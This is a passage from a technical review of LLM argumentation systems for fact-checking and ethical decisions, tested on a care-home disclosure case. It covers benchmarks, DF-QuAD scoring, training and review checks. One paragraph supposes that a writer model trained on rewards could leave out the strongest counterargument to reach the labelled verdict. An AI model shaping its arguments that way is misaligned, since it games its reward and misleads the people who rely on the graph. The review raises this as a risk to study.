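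On CONFACT, the researchers also varied what the final language model received alongside the documents. It was right 80.33% of the time with credibility scores and the list of accepted items, 78.23% with neither, and 76.72% with the list alone, so the formal result on its own made the answers slightly less accurate. However, the method's lead over a decision model that read the same documents was 8.54 points when the semantics rejected at least one item and 2.47 points when it accepted everything. The semantics may help when documents really conflict, which was the case for a minority of claims.

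In the care case, the documents might be a consent form, a nurse's note and a message saying that the woman withdrew her consent. These would quite likely conflict, so the formal step would have something to resolve. But the method resolves conflicts in favor of the more credible item, so if the model rated the signed form as more credible than the message, the old consent would override its withdrawal.

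### Other comparisons

An early test by Castagna and colleagues found a small benefit. They gave 80 two-part questions from a general benchmark, MT-Bench, to a compressed version of Mistral 7B, with and without their pipeline. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers checked its grades. The average score rose from 5.96 to 6.09 with the pipeline. Scores rose most in the humanities, from 7.75 to 8.10, but fell slightly in creative writing and role-play and stayed the same in mathematics. The comparison can't show whether the semantics helped or the model simply benefited from drafting several answers first.

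In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that their system outperforms strong baselines in claim verification. It also builds trees of arguments, but a judge model compares arguments in pairs instead of giving each one a number. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that ArgLLM and ArgRAG often did worse than direct answers. The different scoring could explain the conflict, since choosing the better of two arguments avoids comparing percentages that the model gave separately. But the datasets, models and competing methods also differ, and each team reports the best results for its own system. An independent test of the systems on the same claims would be stronger evidence than either paper.

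Graphs have also been used for forecasting, where predictions can be checked later. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) have two or three agents build separate graphs for the same prediction and then merge the graphs. Some agents draw on outside sources. If two arguments are similar enough and both support or both attack the same point, the program combines them and assigns the average or the highest of their scores. They tested this with six language models on two forecasting datasets and found that merging can improve accuracy, especially with three agents.

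Merging also stops a repeated argument from counting several times under DF-QuAD. Three versions of the health argument, scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, would otherwise combine to about 0.98, but averaging them gives one argument with a score of 0.7. The result supports using several graphs over one, but it doesn't show whether using a graph is better than answering directly.

ArgCheck, a fact-checking system presented at the EMNLP 2026 conference on language processing, has a similar design to Han and colleagues' method for documents. According to Han and colleagues, ArgCheck collects evidence, gives some sources priority over others, computes the grounded extension and uses it to guide a language model's judgment. They did not include ArgCheck in their comparison, so their results can't show which way of ranking evidence works better. A fixed priority among sources seems easier to defend to a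 family than a model's credibility score, because the provider could publish the order of priority in advance.

### What would count as accurate in ethics

No published experiment appears to have tested whether these argument systems make better ethical decisions than the language model alone. Such a test would first need a standard for judging decisions, and standards are hard to set even for factual claims. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decide less, communicate more*, argue that fact-checking in medicine suffers from underspecified claims and "inherently subjective veracity labels". For example, nobody can label "Missing two doses is dangerous" as true or false without knowing the drug and the patient.

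One possible standard is agreement with what most people think. Many moral benchmarks roughly do this by comparing a model's verdicts with human judgments. Galatolo and colleagues object that this ignores the model's reasoning, so a model could get the right answer from a superficial pattern and then fail in an unfamiliar case. They also point out that different cultures can reach opposite verdicts on the same action. In the care case, the result would depend on whether the provider surveyed residents, relatives or the general public.

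The score is also harder to interpret when the people surveyed disagree. If 60% of a panel would keep the woman's secret, a system that always sides with the majority gets a perfect score while disagreeing with 40% of the panel. A researcher could use only dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees, but a language model would probably answer most of those correctly without a graph. Han and colleagues found that the formula helped mainly when the starting answer was uncertain, so a test limited to easy dilemmas might miss any benefit.

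Consistency is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right verdict. A researcher can reorder the background facts or change the daughter's name and count how often the verdict changes. But an assistant that always told the daughter everything would pass this test. A better test would also change facts that ought to matter. Replacing the woman's drug with one that is more dangerous to stop shouldn't make the assistant less willing to tell her daughter, and evidence that the woman is no longer competent should make it give her request less weight. People who disagree about the original case may still agree on how these changes should affect the decision. Since DF-QuAD responds predictably to changes in the scores, the test would mostly check whether the language model raises or lowers a score when it should.

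The standard could also be the user's own values. Galatolo and colleagues discuss proposals for moral assistants that advise people on how to follow principles they have chosen. A value-based argument system suits such an assistant well, because a program can check whether the verdict follows from the woman's ranking of values. Galatolo and colleagues object that the assistant could become an echo chamber, and that someone would still have to decide which principles to rule out. The objection seems weaker when the decision concerns the woman's own medical information, but her ranking can't settle what to do if her illness puts her grandson at risk.

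### Verdicts that can withstand questions

Another approach is to ask whether the reasons for a verdict survive criticism. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model gave a verdict in its own words, with its reasoning and a justification.
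2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and adapted the critical questions for that type to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether its claims were believable and relevant and gave enough reason for the conclusion.

Suppose a model generates an argument that the assistant should tell the daughter in order to protect her mother's health. If the model's reasoning left out the nurse, it might do poorly on the critical question about other ways to reach that goal.

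A defence failed if it received the lowest mark on at least one criterion, and 18.2% of defences failed. GPT-5.4 failed 1.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% and Llama 3.3 failed 50.6%. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the rest. Models usually failed because they qualified their claims when questioned, and only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

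It isn't clear that qualifying a claim should count against a model. If the assistant is asked about the nurse and replies that telling the daughter would then be unnecessary, it has given the better answer. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't separate a justified concession from an evasive one, and that concessions are legitimate when the model is answering to a person affected by the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also both a judge and one of the models tested, although its low marks don't suggest that it favoured itself.

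A good defence of a verdict also doesn't show that the verdict is right. A capable model might defend telling the daughter and keeping the secret equally well, just as the experts in MoReBench wrote equally good reasoning for opposite conclusions. Henselmans and colleagues so propose their test as a minimum requirement, which catches verdicts that rest on contradictions or false premises. An argument system could pass the test more often than a model that answers directly, yet be right no more often.

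In about 72% of cases, the models' reasoning before their verdicts weighed actions against values, the form of argument that Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of that reasoning but 16% of the justifications given after the verdicts. If models also lean toward consequences when they write arguments for a graph, they may produce too many points like "missing her tablets could cause a stroke" and too few like "the assistant gave her its word".

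Researchers could run this test on an ArgLLM by applying the same critical questions to its verdicts and to the model's direct answers. They would probably need far more than 200 dilemmas, because a gain as small as the 1.42 points that Han and colleagues found on debates would amount to about three dilemmas out of 200.

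## Ways of checking what the model supplies

Even a test with thousands of dilemmas would only measure how often argument graphs go wrong. To prevent a wrong disclosure, someone has to catch a false argument or misread link before the formula uses it. Researchers have tried checking a model's work against documents, other models, known answers and the judgment of the person using the system.

### Building the graph from documents

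An ArgLLM writes arguments from what the model learned in training, so it can invent the woman's written agreement without anyone noticing. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025) propose ArgRAG, which builds the graph from retrieved documents instead. A search program finds passages relevant to the claim, and each passage becomes an argument. Han and colleagues, who reran ArgRAG for their own comparison, explain that a language model then labels how each passage bears on the claim and on the other passages, that every argument starts with a base score of 0.5, and that quadratic energy gives the claim's final strength.

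A reader can look up each passage in the file, which makes invented arguments much less likely. The uniform scores also prevent a model from rating the health risk at 0.9 because it favours disclosure. But they give a signed form the same starting score as a jotted-down remark.

Suppose the care file contains the woman's consent form, which supports telling her daughter, and a later message withdrawing her consent, which attacks both the form and the root claim. The message keeps its strength of 0.5, the form falls to 0.4, and the root ends at 0.495, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the file also contains a second scan of the form, and the system treats it as a separate argument with the same links, the root rises to 0.54 and the assistant tells the daughter.

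A model still supplies the links. If it misses the link between the message and the form, the root (with one copy of the form) has a value of exactly 0.5, which Han and colleagues' version counts as "true". Such errors are probably common. The pipeline in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* was given the correct arguments from a collection of medical trial abstracts and had to find the links between them. Its F1 score was 0.52 for finding which arguments were linked and 0.46 for detecting the relation, both higher than the previous best system's.

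A program can flag some suspicious links, such as attacks between two arguments by the same person, since people do not often attack their own arguments. Alfano and colleagues found that a model asked directly for relations relied on surface wording. Of the attacks it reported, 17.75% were between arguments by the same person, compared with 7.17% for their method, which uses the probabilities the model gives each label. A care provider could have staff check every such link. In this case, though, the woman's withdrawal does attack her own earlier consent, and the flagged link might be the most important one in the graph.

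Zhu and colleagues report high accuracy for ArgRAG on two fact-checking benchmarks, PubHealth and RAGuard, but in tests by Han and colleagues it did worse than a plain model given the same documents. When Han and colleagues replaced ArgRAG's uniform scores with scores from a model, accuracy with ten passages rose by only 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The uniform scores therefore explain a small part of the shortfall, and wrong links may explain some of the rest.

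Checking against documents also works only for claims the documents cover. A care file can establish that the woman signed a form, but not how much her request for confidentiality should count.

### Using several models

*MArgE* has several models write arguments for the same claim, in the hope that one will supply what another misses. The experiments used three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini). Each model wrote up to three arguments and chose whether each supported or attacked the claim. At depth 2, each model also wrote up to three replies to each of its own arguments.

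The program then combines the trees by simple union, which keeps every argument, or by semantic merging. Semantic merging uses a small model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges arguments from different trees when their numbers are similar enough.

A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, scores the arguments. It receives each argument with the statement it addresses and assigns one of seven labels, from "certain" (0.95) down to "uncertain" (0.05) in steps of 0.15. The root either starts at 0.5 or gets a score from the same model, and DF-QuAD then computes the final scores. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the claims that Freedman and colleagues compiled.

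| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning puzzles | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote of the three | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Merged arguments, neutral root, depth 1 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Merged arguments, root scored by GPT-4o mini, depth 2 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

Merging clearly helped on the reasoning puzzles. The largest gain, about 13 points on average, came from having the scorer rate the claim itself, as it did for single ArgLLMs.

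The seven labels seem risky for moral arguments. A scorer might reasonably label "she asked for confidence" uncertain, because people disagree about how much such a request should count. The program would convert that label to 0.05, giving the argument almost no weight, although it converts the same label to 0.5 for the root claim. Jin and colleagues use a safer scale in ARGORA. They tell the scoring model to give an adequate argument 0.5 and to expect most scores to fall between 0.30 and 0.70, and they average its ratings on three criteria. Their bounds also rule out an unbeatable score of exactly 1, but a scorer can still overrate medical risks within the narrower range.

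The union scored 0.8 points higher on average than semantic merging. That is a little surprising, since the union counts repeated arguments several times. Repetition may be useful evidence for a factual claim, because each model that gives the same reason adds some support for it. Counting repeats is harder to defend in the care case, where the danger to the woman is the same whether it appears in the output of one model or three.

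The prompts also let the models' own verdicts affect which arguments they supply. Llama and Phi received instructions to decide whether the claim was probably true and then to write mostly arguments for that side. This is sensible for catching false claims, but with a claim like "the assistant should tell the daughter", it would fill the graph with reasons for whichever side the models already favoured.

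Merging the models' arguments cannot add a point that none of them makes, such as that the woman will hide further lapses. Suppose each of three models misses this point 40% of the time. If their omissions are independent, all three miss it only about 6% of the time, but if they always fail together because they learned from similar text, the figure stays at 40%. Kim and colleagues' essays suggest considerable overlap, since five models together still missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made.

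A shared mistake does more damage than a shared omission. If all three models wrongly classify two missed doses of this drug as dangerous, the merged graph contains three arguments supporting the mistake. The separate scorer might give those arguments low scores, as it did in one published example where two poor arguments received 0.05 each, but it could equally make the same mistake. The MArgE experiments did not test for shared mistakes. A simple test would measure how often the merged graph gives the right answer to questions that every model gets wrong individually.

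### Training against known verdicts

Instead of checking the scores one by one, a designer can train a model until its scores lead to correct verdicts. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* does this for claims labelled true, false or uncertain. In its single-layer graphs, the root always starts at 0.5. A final strength of at least 2/3 means "true", at most 1/3 means "false", and anything between them means "uncertain". Training has three phases:

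1. Priming. A small add-on network learns to reproduce the scores that the language model gives when asked directly. The language model itself stays unchanged.
2. Training the scorer. The system scores the arguments for a labelled claim, computes the root with DF-QuAD, and adjusts the scorer, including the language model inside it, to reduce the error (σ(root) − v)². Here v is 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for false.
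3. Training the writer. A separate copy of the language model writes several sets of arguments for each claim and learns to favour those that earn more points. A set earns 100 points if the root lands in the right range, and fewer the further away it lands. For example, a root of 0.55 earns 100 points if the label is "uncertain", 65 if it is "true" and 35 if it is "false".

The second phase works because DF-QuAD is differentiable almost everywhere, so a program can calculate how a small change in each score would change the error. With one argument on each side, σ(root) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (s − a), and the rates of change are

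for the supporter's score s: σ(root) − v

for the attacker's score a: −(σ(root) − v)

Suppose the care graph, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 and a root of 0.55, were labelled "false". The rates are 0.55 and −0.55, so training pushes the health score down and the request score up equally strongly, even if the 0.7 was right and only the 0.8 was wrong. With many claims, some of these misplaced corrections may cancel out, but the verdict alone does not identify which argument was misjudged.

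The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They tested it on 750 claims, split evenly between the three labels, and on 1,746 real-world claims. For the second set they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on each label. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Method | 750 claims | Real-world claims (balanced) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
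| Direct answer, fine-tuned on the labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by rewards | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, nothing trained | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, trained writer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Arguments, both trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the scorer closed the gap between arguments and direct answers, an achievement for a system whose verdict comes entirely from its arguments. But its lead over the best direct method on the 750 claims is within the margin of error (64.3–71.2% against 62.4–69.2%). Training the writer added little.

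Training improved the scorer's verdicts but made it worse at ranking individual arguments. The researchers had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in descending order of quality and measured how well each scorer recovered that order, where 1 is perfect agreement. The untrained scorer reached 0.88, while the trained scorer behind the 67.7% result reached 0.71. Extra training objectives for ranking and for treating paraphrases alike raised the figure to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell to 58.4%. The trade-off may depend on the formula, since a scorer trained with the same objectives and quadratic energy reached 68.0% accuracy. The quality ranking is itself GPT-5's judgment, filtered by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

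This matters a great deal for contestability, because a resident may dispute a particular score, such as the 0.8 for health. A scorer that gets verdicts right but orders the scores poorly gives her a misleading number to dispute.

The extra objectives made scores steadier. For one scorer, the average variance between paraphrases of the same argument fell from 0.013 to 0.005, so the standard deviation fell from roughly 0.11 to 0.07. If errors in the care graph had a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.11, rewording the two arguments would reverse the verdict in about 16% of cases instead of 27%.

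Rewarding the writer could also make graphs more one-sided. If the label is "true" and the root is at 0.55, the writer can most easily raise it above 2/3 by leaving out the strongest attack. The experiments did not measure whether this happened.

### What would replace the labels

The researchers deliberately excluded ethical questions from the test claims. They removed statements of opinion from one of their sources, partly by deleting anything that contained the word "should". This removed "We should ban lotteries" and would also have removed "The assistant should tell the daughter".

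For ethical decisions, the obvious substitute is the verdicts of a panel. Suppose 60% of the panel would tell the daughter and 40% would not. Training on every member's verdict minimises

0.6 · (σ − 1)² + 0.4 · σ²

which is smallest at σ = 0.6. The root's final strength would then estimate the share of the panel in favour of telling, which gives the number a clear meaning that an ordinary ArgLLM's 0.55 lacks. It also turns the threshold of 0.5 into a majority vote. If the provider labelled every disputed case "uncertain" instead, the scorer would learn to balance the arguments whenever people disagree, which is no help in the cases where the assistant needs it.

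A provider could also use what happens afterwards, such as whether the woman or her family complains. But if the assistant keeps the woman's secret, she won't complain about it and her daughter won't know there is anything to complain about, so these records would mostly teach the system to stay silent.

Training the scorer only on the factual arguments seems more promising. Pharmacists can label "two missed doses of this drug carry little risk" as true or false for each drug, and training on these labels would improve the scorer on similar arguments. People would set the scores for confidentiality and the daughter's peace of mind directly.

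### Translating plain English into checked rules

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to translate requests into rules and to answer questions about the case. Users build and explore a case made of facts, assumptions and rules. Some rules allow exceptions ("normally") and some do not ("necessarily"). When two rules conflict, the user can mark one as preferred. A program called ABDA constructs all the arguments, finds the attacks between them and computes the grounded extension, and it repeats this after each change.

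Suppose a nurse types "if she's competent and asked us to keep it private, we shouldn't tell her daughter". The model proposes a formal rule, and the following happens:

1. A program rejects the proposal if it is malformed, refers to a rule that doesn't exist, or reuses a name already taken. The model gets three attempts.
2. A second call to a language model looks for mismatches between the request and the rule. It can warn the nurse but can't block the proposal.
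3. The nurse sees the rule as a sentence and in formal notation, and applies it, refines it or cancels.
4. ABDA recomputes which conclusions it accepts, rejects or leaves undecided.

The program in the first step is reliable, but it can only find errors of form. If the model drops the condition "she is competent", the rule is still well formed. The second model may catch this, and the nurse will notice if she reads carefully, since the rule she sees is "IF she asked for confidence THEN NORMALLY…". A rule wrongly marked "necessarily" instead of "normally" is easier to miss, and nobody could add an exception to it for emergencies.

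When the model answers a question about the case, a program compares every quotation with the passages the tool gave the model. If a quotation doesn't match, the program returns the answer to the model once, and withholds it if the second attempt also fails. This catches all invented text, but an exact quotation can still mislead. If the woman wrote "I no longer agree that my daughter should be told about missed doses", the words "my daughter should be told about missed doses" would pass the check.

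The reasoning also does not use the documents. If a nurse enters "she agreed in writing" as a fact, the fact is valid whether or not the file contains the agreement. The quotation check covers the answers in the chat but not the facts in the graph. A care provider could extend it by requiring a verified quotation for every fact, so that a reviewer at least has a passage to read.

Bowers and colleagues admit a model to the tool only if it passes every test case each time they repeat the tests. They do not report how often users approve a faulty rule. Their main example, a lawsuit between two men over the ownership of a baseball (*Popov v. Hayashi*), takes 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, so by the last few rules a user may be approving them without paying attention.

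### Approving a graph in advance

A provider can spread that effort over many cases by approving a general graph once, as ArgEval's reusable graphs allow. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* reports that ArgEval makes its recommendations at a fraction of the computing cost of the alternatives, because the model only extracts the facts of each case. The larger saving is probably in people's time. If G is the time it takes to review the general graph, c the time to review a fresh graph for one case, and f the time to check one case's extracted facts, then approving the general graph takes less time once the number of cases exceeds

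G / (c − f)

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Reviewing a general graph of 40 arguments at 15 minutes each takes 600 minutes. If a fresh graph takes 12 minutes to review and the facts of a case take 2, the general graph saves 10 minutes per case and makes up its review time after 60 cases. A provider with 200 missed doses a month would reach 60 cases in about nine days. If two reviewers each checked the whole general graph, it would take 120 cases.

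Advance approval also lets a care assistant act at eleven on a Sunday night without waiting for someone to be available, and the reviewers never learn which resident missed her tablets. The reviewers also have time to consult a pharmacist or ask residents what they think, which no one will do for a 12-minute review.

An error in a general graph carries over to later cases, so the provider should estimate how many errors the reviewers miss, for instance by planting some. If the reviewers find eight of ten planted errors, and the planted ones are about as hard to spot as the real ones, they have probably missed about a fifth of the real errors. The general graph will also lack reasons specific to one person, such as this woman's fear of a nursing home, so the assistant should still ask her why she wants secrecy and refer any answer that matches no approved argument to a nurse.

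### Checks for each input

None of these systems uses value labels or a value ordering, though choosing which of two rules to prefer in ABDA-NL is a similar decision. A program could easily check the form of labels and orderings, but people would have to check their content. The program could reject a label that isn't on the agreed list, a ranking changed after the case arose, or a circular ranking, such as one that puts health above autonomy, autonomy above family reassurance, and family reassurance above health.

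| Input | Available checks | What they leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Retrieve them from documents, require verified quotations, merge several models' arguments, have staff approve them in advance | Documents that are wrong or out of date, quotations out of context, points that every model and reviewer misses |
| Links | Reject links to arguments that don't exist, flag people attacking their own arguments, have two people label them separately | Links that are well formed but wrong, pairs on which careful readers disagree |
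| Scores | Give every argument the same score, use a separate scorer, compare scores across paraphrases, train factual scores on known answers | How much a moral reason should count |
| Value labels | Accept only labels from an agreed list, have two people label separately, write down the goal that each argument serves | Arguments that serve several values, values missing from the list |
| Value ordering | Reject loops and gaps, fix the ranking before the case arises, ask the person entitled to set it | Whether the ranking is right, and who is entitled to set it |
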